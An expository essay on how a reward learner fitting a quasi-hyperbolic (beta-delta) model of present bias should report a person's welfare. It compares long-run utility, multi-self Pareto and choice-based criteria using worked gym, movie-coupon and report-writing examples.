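# Whose Utility Counts When a Reward Learner Fits a Present-Biased Model

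## Present bias, self-awareness and what a reward learner must report

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from what the person does. To treat an action as evidence of a preference, the system needs a theory of how preferences lead to actions. The simplest theory is that people choose the option they most prefer, apart from random mistakes.

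That theory fits badly when costs and rewards fall at different times. People plan to exercise next week, and when next week comes they put it off. Economists call this tendency present bias and model it with a formula that gives extra weight to whatever happens now. A reward learner can use the same formula and may predict people's behavior better. But under this formula, a person can rank the same two outcomes one way in advance and the other way when the moment arrives. The learner then has several conflicting utility functions for one person, and the fit doesn't determine which one measures that person's good.

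Writers on the problem have given four main answers. The long-run criterion ranks outcomes as the person sees them from a distance, without the extra weight on the present. The multi-self Pareto criterion ranks one outcome above another only if the person prefers it at some date and never prefers the other. The unambiguous choice criterion, proposed in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008), uses choices instead of utilities and ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Finally, some writers refuse to give the person at one date priority over the person at another.

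### Inverting a model of choice

Much of this work is called inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe it using a behavioral model, which takes a reward function (a number for each thing that can happen) and returns a policy (a rule for what the agent does in each situation). Given an observed policy, an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm looks for a reward function from which the model would have produced it. What the algorithm infers about the person therefore depends on the behavioral model its designers assumed.

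Designers mostly assume that the person is close to optimal. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call this a big limitation where people are still learning how to get what they want. Permanent errors are a harder problem. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A learner that treats every departure from optimality as noise will infer that this person wants to smoke. It will also correctly predict that they smoke tomorrow, so checking its predictions won't reveal the mistake.

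The remedy that Evans and colleagues propose is to put the error into the model. They describe a possible person by a utility function, a set of beliefs about the world, a degree of noise in choice, a strength of discounting, and a type, which fixes whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether they foresee the effect on their own later choices. If θ stands for such a bundle, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

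P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

P(θ) is the learner's prior over θ. P(actions | θ) comes from the choice model, in which the person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(α × expected utility). The person chooses at random when α = 0 and comes close to maximizing expected utility when α is large.

In one of their worked cases, an agent goes out to eat three times, twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian cafe. A learner that assumes the agent is time-consistent infers that it prefers the donut shop and has to treat the cafe visit as noise. The richer model, which allows for time inconsistency, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, in the sense that the cafe has the higher utility once discounting is removed. Treating that utility as the agent's preference is a natural interpretation, but it does not follow from Bayes' rule.

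### The beta-delta model

Evans and colleagues use a hyperbolic discount curve, on which utility at a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + kd). Economists mostly prefer a simpler curve with two parameters, β (beta) and δ (delta), which they call quasi-hyperbolic. Let uₜ be the utility that a person experiences in period t. The person's current utility at date t, the objective that governs choice at that date, is

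Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Utility now has a weight of 1, and utility k periods ahead has a weight of βδᵏ. The parameter δ stands for ordinary impatience, which builds up steadily with delay. The parameter β, when it lies below 1, cuts everything that is not now by the same fraction, and this cut is the present bias. With β at 1 the formula reduces to exponential discounting, the standard model in economics. Long-run utility is what remains when the cut goes:

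V = u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin motivate V by imagining a period 0 in which the person has nothing to decide. Every other period is then in the future, so β multiplies them all equally and doesn't affect which outcome the person prefers.

The conflict arises because the person gives extra weight to whichever day is the present. Suppose that β is 1/2 and δ is 1. On Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday both count half, so the person trades utility between them one for one. On Tuesday, Tuesday counts in full while Wednesday still counts half, so the person will give up almost two units on Wednesday to gain one immediately. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, shows that for any β below 1, the rate at which a person trades period t+1 against period t+2 shifts by a factor of 1/β once period t+1 arrives. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an everyday example.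 Virtually everyone asked in February would rather do seven hours of an unpleasant job on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but they expect that most people would put it off if asked on April 1.

Economists usually treat a present-biased person as a series of selves, each of which is just the person choosing at a particular date. This lets an analyst study the person's choices as a game between players who move in turn, without assuming that the person has separate minds.

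A learner cannot drop β and put all impatience into δ, as a calculation in *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) shows. Under exponential discounting, someone who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow would weigh utility a year away at 0.99 to the power 365, or about 0.026, of utility today. Nobody is that impatient over a year, so any noticeable discounting from one day to the next is evidence of present bias.

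Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied people whose discounting is not exponential and who therefore want to constrain their own future choices. Laibson credits him with the first formal theory of commitment in economics. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the β-δ weights in 1968 to model altruism between generations. Laibson's 1997 article applied them to conflict within one person and named them quasi-hyperbolic. O'Donoghue and Rabin then coined the term "present-biased preferences" and worked out how much depends on whether people foresee their own bias.

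### Foreseeing one's own bias

β and δ fix what a person wants at each date. They do not fix what the person does, because a choice today often depends on what the person expects to do tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, capture the expectation with one more number, β̂ (beta-hat), the β that the person expects to have in all future periods. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β and predicts their own behavior correctly. A naive person has β̂ = 1 and expects no present bias at all from tomorrow on. A partially naive person has a β̂ somewhere between β and 1: they expect some present bias, but too little of it. The model makes people certain of their β̂ even when it is wrong, a simplification that its inventors doubt matters much to their results.

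Naive and sophisticated people can have identical preferences and still act very differently. In an example from *Doing It Now or Later*, a person with β of 1/2 has a coupon for one movie on any of the next four Saturdays, and the movies improve each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. A person without present bias waits for the 13. The naive person plans to do the same and waits for two weeks, but on the third Saturday takes the 8, because waiting is worth only half of 13. The sophisticated person reasons backwards and knows they would take the 8 on the third Saturday. Waiting on the second Saturday is therefore worth only half of 8, so they would take the 5. That makes waiting on the first Saturday worth only half of 5, so they take the 3.

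Because this person foresaw how they would choose later, they used the coupon on the worst of the four movies. A reward learner that assumed optimal choice would infer that they liked that movie best.

O'Donoghue and Rabin think that most real people are a mix of the two types. Some people sign up for Christmas savings clubs or alcohol clinics, which suggests that they expect to lack willpower later and want a commitment, a choice made now that binds their later selves. Yet people also keep predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow that they lacked today.

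### The gym example

The following small example adapts one by Skalse and Abate, with different payoffs and the β-δ formula in place of their hyperbolic curve.

A person has a baseline utility of 10 in each of three periods. In period 1 they can buy a gym membership, which lowers that period's utility by 1, or stay home. In period 2 a member can exercise, which lowers that period's utility by 6, or skip. Exercising adds 10 to utility in period 3. Here β = 1/2 and δ = 1. For each of the three possible outcomes, the table gives its value to the self in each period and its long-run utility.

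| Outcome | Utility in periods 1, 2, 3 | U₁ | U₂ | U₃ | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: buy and exercise | 9, 4, 20 | 21 | 14 | 20 | 33 |
| S: buy and skip | 9, 10, 10 | 19 | 15 | 10 | 29 |
| H: stay home | 10, 10, 10 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 |

Each current utility covers only its own date and later ones. U₂ is therefore the same for S and H, because the cost of joining is in the past by period 2.

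The costs are in utility, not dollars. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn newcomers that discounting depends on when people feel an effect, and that money paid today mostly comes out of later consumption. The cost of 1 is best read as the hassle of signing up. Moving it to period 2 or 3 would change the totals but not the behavior.

In period 1, the naive person values buying and then exercising at 9 + ½(4 + 20) = 21, and staying home at 10 + ½(10 + 10) = 20. They expect to exercise if they buy, because without present bias in period 2, exercising would be worth 4 + 20 = 24 and skipping would be worth 20. So they buy. But they are still present-biased in period 2, when exercising is worth 4 + ½(20) = 14 and skipping is worth 10 + ½(10) = 15, so they skip. They end up with S, the outcome they ranked last in period 1.

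The sophisticated person does the period-2 calculation in period 1 and sees that they will skip, so E is not a real option for them. They choose between S, valued at 19, and H, valued at 20, and stay home.

Someone who could commit themselves in period 1 would reach E, for instance by giving a friend a deposit that they lose if they do not exercise. The sophisticated person would give up as much as 1 unit of present utility for this commitment, the difference between 21 and 20. The naive person sees no use for it because they expect to exercise anyway.

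A partially naive person behaves like either a sophisticated person or a fully naive one, depending on β̂, the β they expect to have in period 2. They predict that they will exercise if 4 + 20β̂ is larger than 10 + 10β̂, or when β̂ is above 0.6. With a true β of 0.5, someone whose β̂ is 0.55 stays home, as a sophisticated person does, while someone whose β̂ is 0.65 buys and skips. Every true β between 1/4 and 0.6 produces the same behavior, because the period-1 self prefers E to H whenever β exceeds 1/4 and the period-2 self skips whenever β is below 0.6.

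Buying and then skipping is hard to explain without present bias. H gives the person at least as much utility as S in every period, and more in period 1, so nobody who knew they would skip would buy. A learner that assumes time consistency has to treat the purchase or the missed session as a mistake, or suppose that something unforeseen happened in between. If it instead allows for a naive, present-biased person, it can explain both choices with one set of period utilities.

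### Several reports from one fit

Suppose the inversion recovers the true β, δ, β̂ and period utilities. (How far behavior can reveal these is a separate problem.) The learner must still report something as the person's utility, and the same values support several reports.

The learner could report long-run utility, V, which puts E at 33, H at 30 and S at 29. This ranking is complete and stays the same from one date to the next. But neither of the selves who make a choice in the example maximizes V. The period-1 self ranks the three outcomes in the same order only because the cost of joining is low enough. If joining cost 3 instead of 1, E would still beat H on V, by 31 to 30, but the period-1 self would prefer H by 20 to 19 and would not join even if a binding contract were available.

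The learner could instead report the current utility at a given date, but someone has to pick the date. Exercise scores higher than skipping under U₁ (21 to 19) and U₃ (20 to 10), but lower under U₂ (14 to 15). By period 3 the effort is over, so U₃ counts only the benefit. An assistant that took its goal from U₁ in period 1 and from U₂ in period 2 might help the person sign a binding contract and then help them get out of it.

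The learner could avoid choosing a date by reporting a list with one number for each of the three points of view: (21, 14, 20) for E, (19, 15, 10) for S and (20, 15, 10) for H. Whoever uses the numbers would then decide how to weigh them. But a designer who wants an assistant to maximize one thing must still combine the three numbers into one, and even adding them up is a decision about how much each self counts.

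The remaining possibility is a partial ranking, in which the learner reports only the comparisons that pass some test, such as agreement among the selves, and leaves the other pairs unranked. How many comparisons it can report depends on the test.

More observations of the same kind would make the estimates of β and the period utilities more precise, but would not help choose among these reports. Economists who use the model have long faced the same problem. Bernheim and Rangel observe that analysts tend to adopt either the long-run criterion or the multi-self Pareto criterion. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who favor long-run utility, concede that there is "no agreed-upon welfare criterion" and advise analysts to state their assumption and check whether their conclusions hold under a different one.

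### Prediction, welfare and action

"Learning what a person wants" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is empirical: which model predicts the person's behavior? β̂ is central to the answer. With the same tastes and the same β, the naive person ends up at S and the sophisticated person at H. But β̂ doesn't appear in V or in any Uₜ, so a learner could have every utility in the table right and still predict the wrong outcome. In the smoker's case, the opposite can happen, and a learner can predict the behavior correctly with the wrong utilities. Skalse and Abate make a related distinction between imitation learning, where a learned reward function only has to help reproduce behavior, and preference elicitation, where it has to match what the person actually prefers.

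Which utility measures the person's good is a question about value, so predicting choices well does not answer it. Bernheim and Rangel treat utility functions as devices for organizing and predicting choices, with no direct part in judgments of welfare, which they think should rest on the choices themselves. But they grant that choices conflict too. They imagine someone who picks y over x when choosing a day ahead and x over y when choosing on the spot. One observer might trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from temptation, while another might trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it in advance. Bernheim and Rangel argue that patterns of choice alone cannot settle that dispute.

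An answer about welfare does not settle what an assistant should do. Suppose the naive person is about to buy the membership. An assistant could tell them that they will probably skip, and if they believe it they will stay home, which replaces S with H. It could offer a contract that binds them to exercise, which leads to E. It could also say nothing now and urge them to exercise in period 2. Even if V is the right measure, so that E is the best outcome, a designer still has to decide whether the assistant may press a contract on someone who did not ask for one, and how much to risk on an estimate of β that may be wrong. If there is no way to rank the selves, the assistant still has to choose what to do, and an honest forecast might be defensible on grounds unrelated to which self counts.

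## Judging welfare by the long-run self

The long-run criterion ranks outcomes by V, so in the gym example it ranks exercising (33) above both staying home (30) and buying but skipping (29). O'Donoghue and Rabin, who adopted this standard in *Doing It Now or Later*, describe the long-run perspective as what you would wish now about your own future behavior if you were fully informed. They assign this perspective to the self in a fictitious period 0, for whom every outcome lies in the future, so β favors none of them.

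### The period-0 self and the first real self

The self in period 0 differs from the self who makes the first real choice, though the two are easy to confuse. The later self already has a present to favor and maximizes U₁, which contains β. The gym example doesn't show the difference because U₁ and V rank its three outcomes in the same order, but a task from the same article does.

A person has to write a report for work on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's movie. The movies improve each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday the person picks, so only the value of the missed movie varies. As before, β is 1/2 and δ is 1.

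Someone without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst movie. The naive person compares a cost of 3 today with a cost of 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and decides to wait. They wait again the next week, when the comparison is 5 against half of 8, and the week after, when it is 8 against half of 13, so they miss the best movie. The sophisticated person knows that they would wait on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday they would therefore be choosing between 5 now and half of 13, and would write the report then. Knowing this, they can safely see the first movie.

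The table compares these results with the coupon example, in which the same four movies were rewards instead of costs. Losses are measured in V, relative to the person without present bias.

| Person | Writes the report on | Loss | Uses the coupon on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Saturday 1 | 0 | Saturday 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Saturday 2 | 2 | Saturday 1 | 10 |
| Naive | Saturday 4 | 10 | Saturday 3 | 5 |

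On the first Saturday, the actual self values today's movie at 3 and next week's at 2.5, so they want to write the report on the second Saturday. The period-0 self values the movies at 1.5 and 2.5 and wants the report written on the first Saturday. If the person could sign a binding contract on the first Saturday, they would commit to the second, which is 2 units worse than the best outcome under V. A designer who treats the person's initial plan as the long-run criterion will get this case wrong. The gap matters less when the first period is short. Bernheim and Rangel derive a similar standard from choices, with U₁ in place of V.

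Eight of the 10 units the naive person loses come from a false forecast of their own behavior, because a person with the same β who forecast it correctly would give up 5 units instead of 13. All four Saturday selves would also rather have the report written on the second Saturday than on the fourth, so we can call those 8 units a loss without favoring the long-run self. The other 2 units, the difference between the second Saturday and the first, are a loss only if V is the right measure. O'Donoghue and Rabin similarly note that most of the welfare comparisons in their article are roughly ones on which all the selves agree.

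### How much a small bias can cost

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a small departure from the standard model, with β close to 1, can matter a great deal. Who suffers depends on whether the cost or the reward comes first.

Let M be the largest reward or cost that a task can involve. The worst possible loss is then 2M, which a person suffers if they could have had a reward of M at no cost and instead pay a cost of M for no reward. Take a task with an immediate cost and a delayed reward. The sophisticated person knows exactly when they will act if they wait, so a delay is a single decision. Suppose that the best date offers a reward of v at a cost of c, and that waiting leads to an outcome with long-run utility W. The person waits only if βW is larger than βv − c. Dividing by β and rearranging gives

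(v − c) − W < c × (1 − β)/β

The left side is the loss from waiting. It cannot exceed about 11 percent of M when β is 0.9, or about 1 percent when β is 0.99.

A naive person has no such protection, because they make the decision again every day. Suppose that β is 0.99 and that an unpleasant task becomes 1 percent more costly each day. Doing it today costs 1, and doing it tomorrow costs 1.01, which feels like 0.9999. The person puts it off, expecting to do it tomorrow, but tomorrow the comparison is the same. After 70 days the cost has doubled. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any β below 1, some schedule of costs and rewards brings the naive person's loss arbitrarily close to 2M.

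When the reward is immediate, the pattern reverses, and the sophisticated person can lose more than the naive one. Suppose that a reward grows by 1 percent a day until a final day, again with β at 0.99. The naive person plans to wait until the end but takes the reward one day early, at a loss of about 1 percent. The sophisticated person foresees doing the same. Two days before the end, they therefore expect waiting to bring a reward only 1 percent larger, so they would take the current one. The same reasoning applies on every earlier day, so they take the reward on the first day, when it is smallest. Their loss can approach 2M.

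These are worst cases over all possible schedules, not estimates of how much present bias harms a typical person. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against reading them too literally. A little uncertainty might interrupt the backward reasoning, and naive people might eventually notice that they procrastinate, although the economists doubt that people apply such lessons to their current project.

The pattern also depends on the person having to act exactly once. In another of their examples, β is 1/2 and three successive dates offer immediate rewards of 6, 11 and 21, each of which takes one coupon. With one coupon, the sophisticated person takes 6 and the naive person takes 11. With two coupons, the naive person uses them on the first two dates and gets a total of 17. The sophisticated person sees that waiting on the first date will force them to use a coupon on each of the other two, so they wait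 and get 32.

A sophisticated person can also err by doing an unpleasant task too early. Suppose that someone can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, for rewards of 12, 18 and 18 at costs of 3, 8 and 13. Saturday is best by V, at 10. But a sophisticated person with a β of 1/2 knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, which is worth only 5, so they write it on Friday, for 9. An observer might wrongly take the early start as a sign of self-control.

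### Is present bias a lapse?

These are losses only if V measures the person's good. The most direct defense of using V this way is that β describes a lapse, not something the person values. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that economists often use β to model self-control problems, in which people pursue immediate gratification from day to day. If the extra weight on the present is a failure to act on one's values, it doesn't belong in a measure of how well one's life goes. O'Donoghue and Rabin find this view in George Akerlof's 1991 work on procrastination, where today's costs seem larger than they are under the person's true preferences, as in an illusion.

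Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, report that many of the economists who use the β-δ model judge welfare by the long-run self. They also describe a choice that clearly goes against the chooser's interests. American visitors to London step into the street after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. They want to cross safely and would thank anyone who pulled them back, so nobody concludes that they have a strong taste for looking left.

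Present bias is harder to classify, because the same behavior can be a lapse or a reasonable choice. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a person who becomes fat from eating potato chips, which has two plausible explanations. The person may have a harmful self-control problem, in which case they buy too many chips at the going price, or they may enjoy the chips enough to accept the weight, in which case they buy the right amount.

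In their handbook chapter *Behavioral Public Economics* (2018), Bernheim and Taubinsky argue that the model cannot show which of these readings is correct. In their example, Norma prefers salad when she thinks about lunch beforehand but pizza when lunchtime comes. An economist who favors the long-run criterion says that immediacy biases Norma toward pizza, but the model fits equally well if her earlier preference for salad is the error.

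The algebra allows either reading. Dividing Uₜ by β gives

Uₜ/β = (1/β)uₜ + δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …

Dividing a person's utility function by a positive constant doesn't change their choices. If the present-bias parameter β is 1/2, the person can therefore be described as counting the future at half its worth or the present at double its worth. An analyst can't tell from the choices which weight to correct, or whether either needs correcting.

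Bernheim and Taubinsky want evidence of a mistake that does not assume what the person truly prefers. They call a choice a mistake only if the person would choose differently in some other situation where the same option is available, and the choice rests on a misunderstanding of the options or their consequences. The London pedestrian's choice clearly meets both conditions. Norma's fails the second, since she knows what pizza is and what it does to her health. Saying that she suffers from weakness of will assumes that her real objective is the one she had before lunch.

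The test counts only some of a naive person's choices as mistakes. In the gym example, the naive person buys a membership in period 1 because they wrongly believe they will exercise. In period 2 they understand what skipping means, so the purchase counts as a mistake but the skipped session does not. In the report-writing task, the naive person delays on the second Saturday because of a false belief about what they will do on the third. Someone who knew the truth would act at once, so this delay does count as a mistake. Bernheim and Taubinsky's standard therefore supports correcting false forecasts, but not setting β to 1.

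Bernheim and Taubinsky accept one kind of evidence against choices made on the spot. Addictive substances disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so the system gives addicts inflated forecasts when those cues are present. This is the kind of misunderstanding of consequences they require, but it is specific to addiction, and they find little general evidence that people misunderstand their options whenever consequences are immediate. They would prefer economists to say "present focus" rather than "present bias". They also suspect some supporters of the long-run criterion of "type-A paternalism", in which successful workaholics impose their own values on everyone else.

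That suspicion is fair when the delayed benefit is savings or professional success, but it fits the coupon example poorly, because there the long-run self wants a better movie. V is higher for whatever produces more utility over the whole period, which can be leisure.

Another defense of on-the-spot choices is that people may judge their needs best when those needs are immediate. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine a man ordering lunch for a meeting a week away. He may order a sandwich or a salad depending on whether he decides just after eating or later in the afternoon, when he is hungry. Hunger might distort his judgment, or it might draw his attention to something he will care about at the meeting.

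If being close to an experience gives people better information about it, a reward learner should put that information into the period utilities, not into β. Suppose the gym member has no present bias. They expect exercise to reduce their utility by 6 and discover in period 2 that it reduces it by 11. They buy the membership because they expect a V of 33, then skip because exercising is now worth 19 and skipping 20. They behave exactly like the naive person in the original example. But with the true reduction, V is 28 for E, 29 for S and 30 for H, so exercising goes from the best outcome to the worst. This objection does not undermine the long-run criterion as a principle, but a learner that mistakes new information for present bias will apply the criterion to the wrong utilities.

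Bernheim and Rangel also report the complaint that even someone who thinks the present gets too much weight may hesitate to give short-run preferences no significance, which is what setting β to 1 does. The complaint matters less in some cases than in others. Let b be the weight the future deserves relative to the present. The long-run criterion sets b at 1, while the person's choices in period 2 use 0.5. Exercising beats skipping in period 2 whenever b is above 0.6, the same threshold that applied to β̂. In the report-writing task, the first Saturday beats the second if 3 is less than 5b, which again requires b to be above 0.6. A designer can therefore agree with the long-run criterion about both cases and still grant that much of the present's extra weight is legitimate.

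### Counting the selves

Bernheim and Rangel also give an argument that does not depend on calling β a lapse. They count every self's view and observe that most of the selves agree. For example, on each of the first 49 days, days 50 and 51 both lie in the future and β reduces their weights equally, so the person trades one against the other at the rate δ. The person uses βδ only on day 50.

They report a matching formal result. If a person's horizon is long enough and an analyst combines the selves' preferences by any of a large class of well-behaved rules, the combined ranking comes close to V, because each self's influence shrinks toward zero as the number of selves grows. O'Donoghue and Rabin make the same point informally against the multi-self Pareto criterion, which often leaves two plans unranked even when virtually every self much prefers one and a single self prefers the other.

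The same argument applies to moods as well as dates. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who is usually in a "cold" state but occasionally enters a brief "hot" state with different preferences. As the hot episodes become shorter, the share of life spent in the cold state approaches 100 percent, so a rule that weights preferences by how often they prevail ends up using the cold ones. The hot episodes can still shape the person's life, because a decision made during one, such as using a drug, may have lasting effects. In that case, the preferences that best measure welfare predict behavior poorly.

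The size of the majority that sides with the long-run self depends on which dates are compared. The day-1 self is the only real self who can still choose between day 1 and day 2, and it discounts day 2 by βδ. Only the fictitious period-0 self disagrees. In the gym example, the period-1 self discounts the benefit in period 3 relative to the effort in period 2 by δ, and the period-2 self discounts it by βδ, so the two are evenly split. To say that every self but one agrees, an analyst must also count the selves who come after both dates and decide how they value the past. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel object to any specific assumption about how they do, because nobody can choose past consumption and so no choice can test it.

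The count also changes if it includes only the decisions people actually face. In the report-writing task, a person decides each Saturday only whether to write the report now, and never chooses between two future dates. β therefore matters in every decision in the task, and the person never gets to act on the views that make up the majority for δ. Much of daily life is similar, since people mostly decide whether to eat chips when the chips are in front of them.

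A defender of the long-run criterion can answer that making a choice often doesn't show good judgment. Bernheim and Taubinsky make the general point that if the situations that produce errors are far more common than those that do not, the unusual choices may be the best guide to welfare. But this answer counts equally against relying on a majority of selves, because the 49 earlier selves may all share one mistake about what day 50 will be like.

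The theorem also assumes that no single self keeps a fixed share of influence as the number of selves grows. Someone who thinks the self who has to exercise deserves a special say, however many other selves there are, will reject this assumption. The preponderance argument best suits someone who already thinks the selves deserve roughly equal weight and wants to know what follows over a long life.

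### Former selves and first selves

The remaining argument for V appeals to what people plan and endorse. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, describe the usual rationale as helping people reach the goals they had before self-control problems interfered. On this view, the long-run criterion holds people to their own intentions rather than to an outside standard.

Critics reply that the selves who formed those intentions no longer exist. Caliendo and Findley quote the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who complain of a planner "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves". By period 2 of the gym example, the self who wanted to exercise is gone, and the present self, who has to do it, would rather not.

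The period-3 self also has an interest in the choice, since it gets 20 if the person exercises and 10 if they skip. A planner who urges exercise in period 2 is therefore acting for a future self as well as the former one. A critic can answer that the period-2 self already counts this benefit at half its value, so the disagreement is again about whether half is enough.

The objection is also weaker before the moment of choice, because at any date the person's current preferences match V on trade-offs that lie wholly in the future. If an assistant helps someone today to arrange next month's savings, their current self supports the plan. The objection about former selves applies fully only when the assistant holds the person to the plan next month, after they have changed their mind.

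Ariel Rubinstein's objection, which Caliendo and Findley also quote, is that using the first self's utility as the basis for welfare is arbitrary. This is a serious objection to U₁, since the first self favors its own present just as every other self does. It is weaker against V, because O'Donoghue and Rabin's period-0 self has authority only because it has no stake in the present, and it is placed at the start of the sequence to ensure that. The doubt about hunger and lunch still applies, since a self with no stake in the present may also fail to appreciate what matters to the selves who do.

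Caliendo and Findley offer a reply that does not require favoring the first self. They compare the plan that is best for the period-0 self with what a sophisticated person will do, and ask whether all the selves might prefer the plan. In their main example, a tree bears one fruit at every date except the last. The person can eat it at once or leave it to ripen until the next date, when it tastes better. Suppose unripe fruit is worth 1, ripe fruit is worth 2 and β is 0.4. Ripe fruit tomorrow is worth only 0.8 today, so the person always eats the fruit unripe.

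With two dates there is one fruit, and the first self prefers to eat it now. With three dates there are two fruits. If everyone gives in, the first self gets 1 now and 0.4 from the next date, or 1.4 in total. If everyone waits, it gets nothing now but 0.8 from each of the two later dates, or 1.6 in total. The other two selves also prefer the patient plan, whatever weight they put on the past. Each self gives up one indulgence and in return avoids the effects of the others' impatience, so the patient plan becomes more attractive as the number of dates grows. If ripe fruit is only a third better than unripe fruit, it takes six dates for the selves to agree on the patient plan.

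The reply works better for habits than for single decisions. In the gym example as it stands, the sophisticated person stays home, and the period-2 self still prefers that to exercising, by 15 to 14. Caliendo and Findley also assume sophistication throughout. They find it hard to say what welfare is for a naive self, who expects a future that will not happen. They compare only two complete plans, so their result doesn't establish that the period-0 plan is better than some compromise among the selves.

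Bernheim and Taubinsky explain why asking people which of their selves should decide fails. The question has to come before the choices it is about, so people answer it from a distance. If they side with their long-run plans, that is another judgment made in advance, and it will persuade only someone who already trusts such judgments over the ones people make on the spot.

### The criterion in use

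Despite these disputes, Bernheim and Rangel wrote in 2005 that setting β to 1 for welfare analysis had become standard practice in work on quasi-hyperbolic discounting. They called behavioral economists "somewhat cavalier" about such choices. As Bernheim and Taubinsky describe the procedure, many analysts estimate the model's parameters from ordinary choices or from experiments on time preference, set β to 1, and calculate what the person would then choose. In effect, they judge welfare only by choices without immediate consequences, and use the model to infer the ones nobody has observed. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did much the same for a reward learner when they treated the option with the higher undiscounted utility as the one their agent prefers.

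Bernheim and Taubinsky's framework allows this calculation. An analyst may exclude on-the-spot choices if the analyst says so openly and gives evidence for excluding them. But Bernheim and Taubinsky reject the habit of treating the exclusion as though the model had established it. A reward learner that reports V should therefore also report the exclusion as an assumption, since a user who trusts on-the-spot choices would draw a different conclusion from the same fit.

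By this criterion, it can also be better to leave people with false beliefs. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine consumers who overestimate the benefits of compound interest but whose present bias is so strong that they still save too little. Teaching them the truth about interest would make them save even less, which would lower V. The coupon example has the same structure. If an assistant tells the naive person that they will give in on the third Saturday, the person becomes sophisticated, uses the coupon at once and gets 3 instead of 8. An assistant that maximized only V, and could only choose whether to tell them, would therefore say nothing.

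Bernheim and Taubinsky propose education to correct the misunderstanding and opportunities for commitment to address the present bias. These remedies work in the coupon example. On the first Saturday, a person who gives the future half weight values the best movie, worth 13, at 6.5 and the movie now showing at 3. Someone whose misunderstanding has been corrected and who can commit to waiting will do so, and will see the best movie.

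## Judging welfare by agreement among all selves

The long-run criterion resolves conflicts among a person's selves by judging outcomes from one point of view. The multi-self Pareto criterion treats the person at different dates as a group and applies a test economists use for groups, under which a change is an improvement if it makes at least one self better off and none worse off. If the selves disagree about which of two outcomes is better, the criterion does not rank those outcomes.

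This restraint is the criterion's main attraction. *Liberal parentalism* (Heifetz, 2021) considers a parent who can hold a child to a plan that the child could not keep alone. If the parent makes only changes that the child judges, in every period, to be better than what the child would otherwise do, the child will always welcome them. Such interventions therefore look hard to object to.

Outcome x weakly dominates outcome y if Uₜ(x) is at least as high as Uₜ(y) for every self and higher for at least one. It strictly dominates y if Uₜ(x) is higher for every self. The multi-self Pareto criterion requires only weak dominance.

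In the gym example, the utilities of the three selves are (21, 14, 20) for E, (20, 15, 10) for H and (19, 15, 10) for S. H weakly dominates S, because the period-1 self prefers it and the other two are indifferent. The naive person, who buys a membership and then skips (S), therefore ends up worse off than by staying home (H). A learner can establish this without estimating β, because staying home gives at least as much utility as S in every period.

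The criterion ranks neither of the other pairs. The period-1 and period-3 selves prefer E to H, but the period-2 self prefers H, by 15 to 14. The period-2 self also prevents a ranking of E and S. Like Bernheim and Taubinsky's test, the criterion therefore counts the purchase, but not the skipped session, as a mistake.

Sophisticated people can also end up with dominated outcomes. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's coupon example, the sophisticated person foresees their own bias and so uses the coupon on the first Saturday, for a movie worth 3. The naive person waits until the third Saturday and sees one worth 8. The first Saturday's self prefers the naive person's result, since it gives future rewards half weight and half of 8 is more than 3. The selves on the next two Saturdays also prefer that result, and the last self is indifferent.

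### Agreement and long-run utility

A short calculation connects this criterion to V. Let Vₜ be long-run utility counted from date t onward. Then

Vₜ = uₜ + δVₜ₊₁ and Uₜ = uₜ + βδVₜ₊₁

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

Vₜ = Uₜ + (1 − β)δVₜ₊₁

The same equation holds for Vₜ₊₁, Vₜ₊₂ and so on. Substituting each into the one before it, starting from period 1, gives

V = U₁ + (1 − β)δU₂ + [(1 − β)δ]²U₃ + …

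Long-run utility is therefore a weighted sum of the selves' current utilities, in which the self k periods on has a weight of (1 − β)δ to the power k. In the gym example the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4:

- E: 21 + 7 + 5 = 33
- H: 20 + 7.5 + 2.5 = 30
- S: 19 + 7.5 + 2.5 = 29

All the weights are positive when β is below 1, so any change that helps some self and hurts none raises V. Someone who accepts the long-run criterion can therefore accept every ranking that the Pareto criterion gives. The reverse does not hold, because V also ranks E above H, and the selves disagree about that pair.

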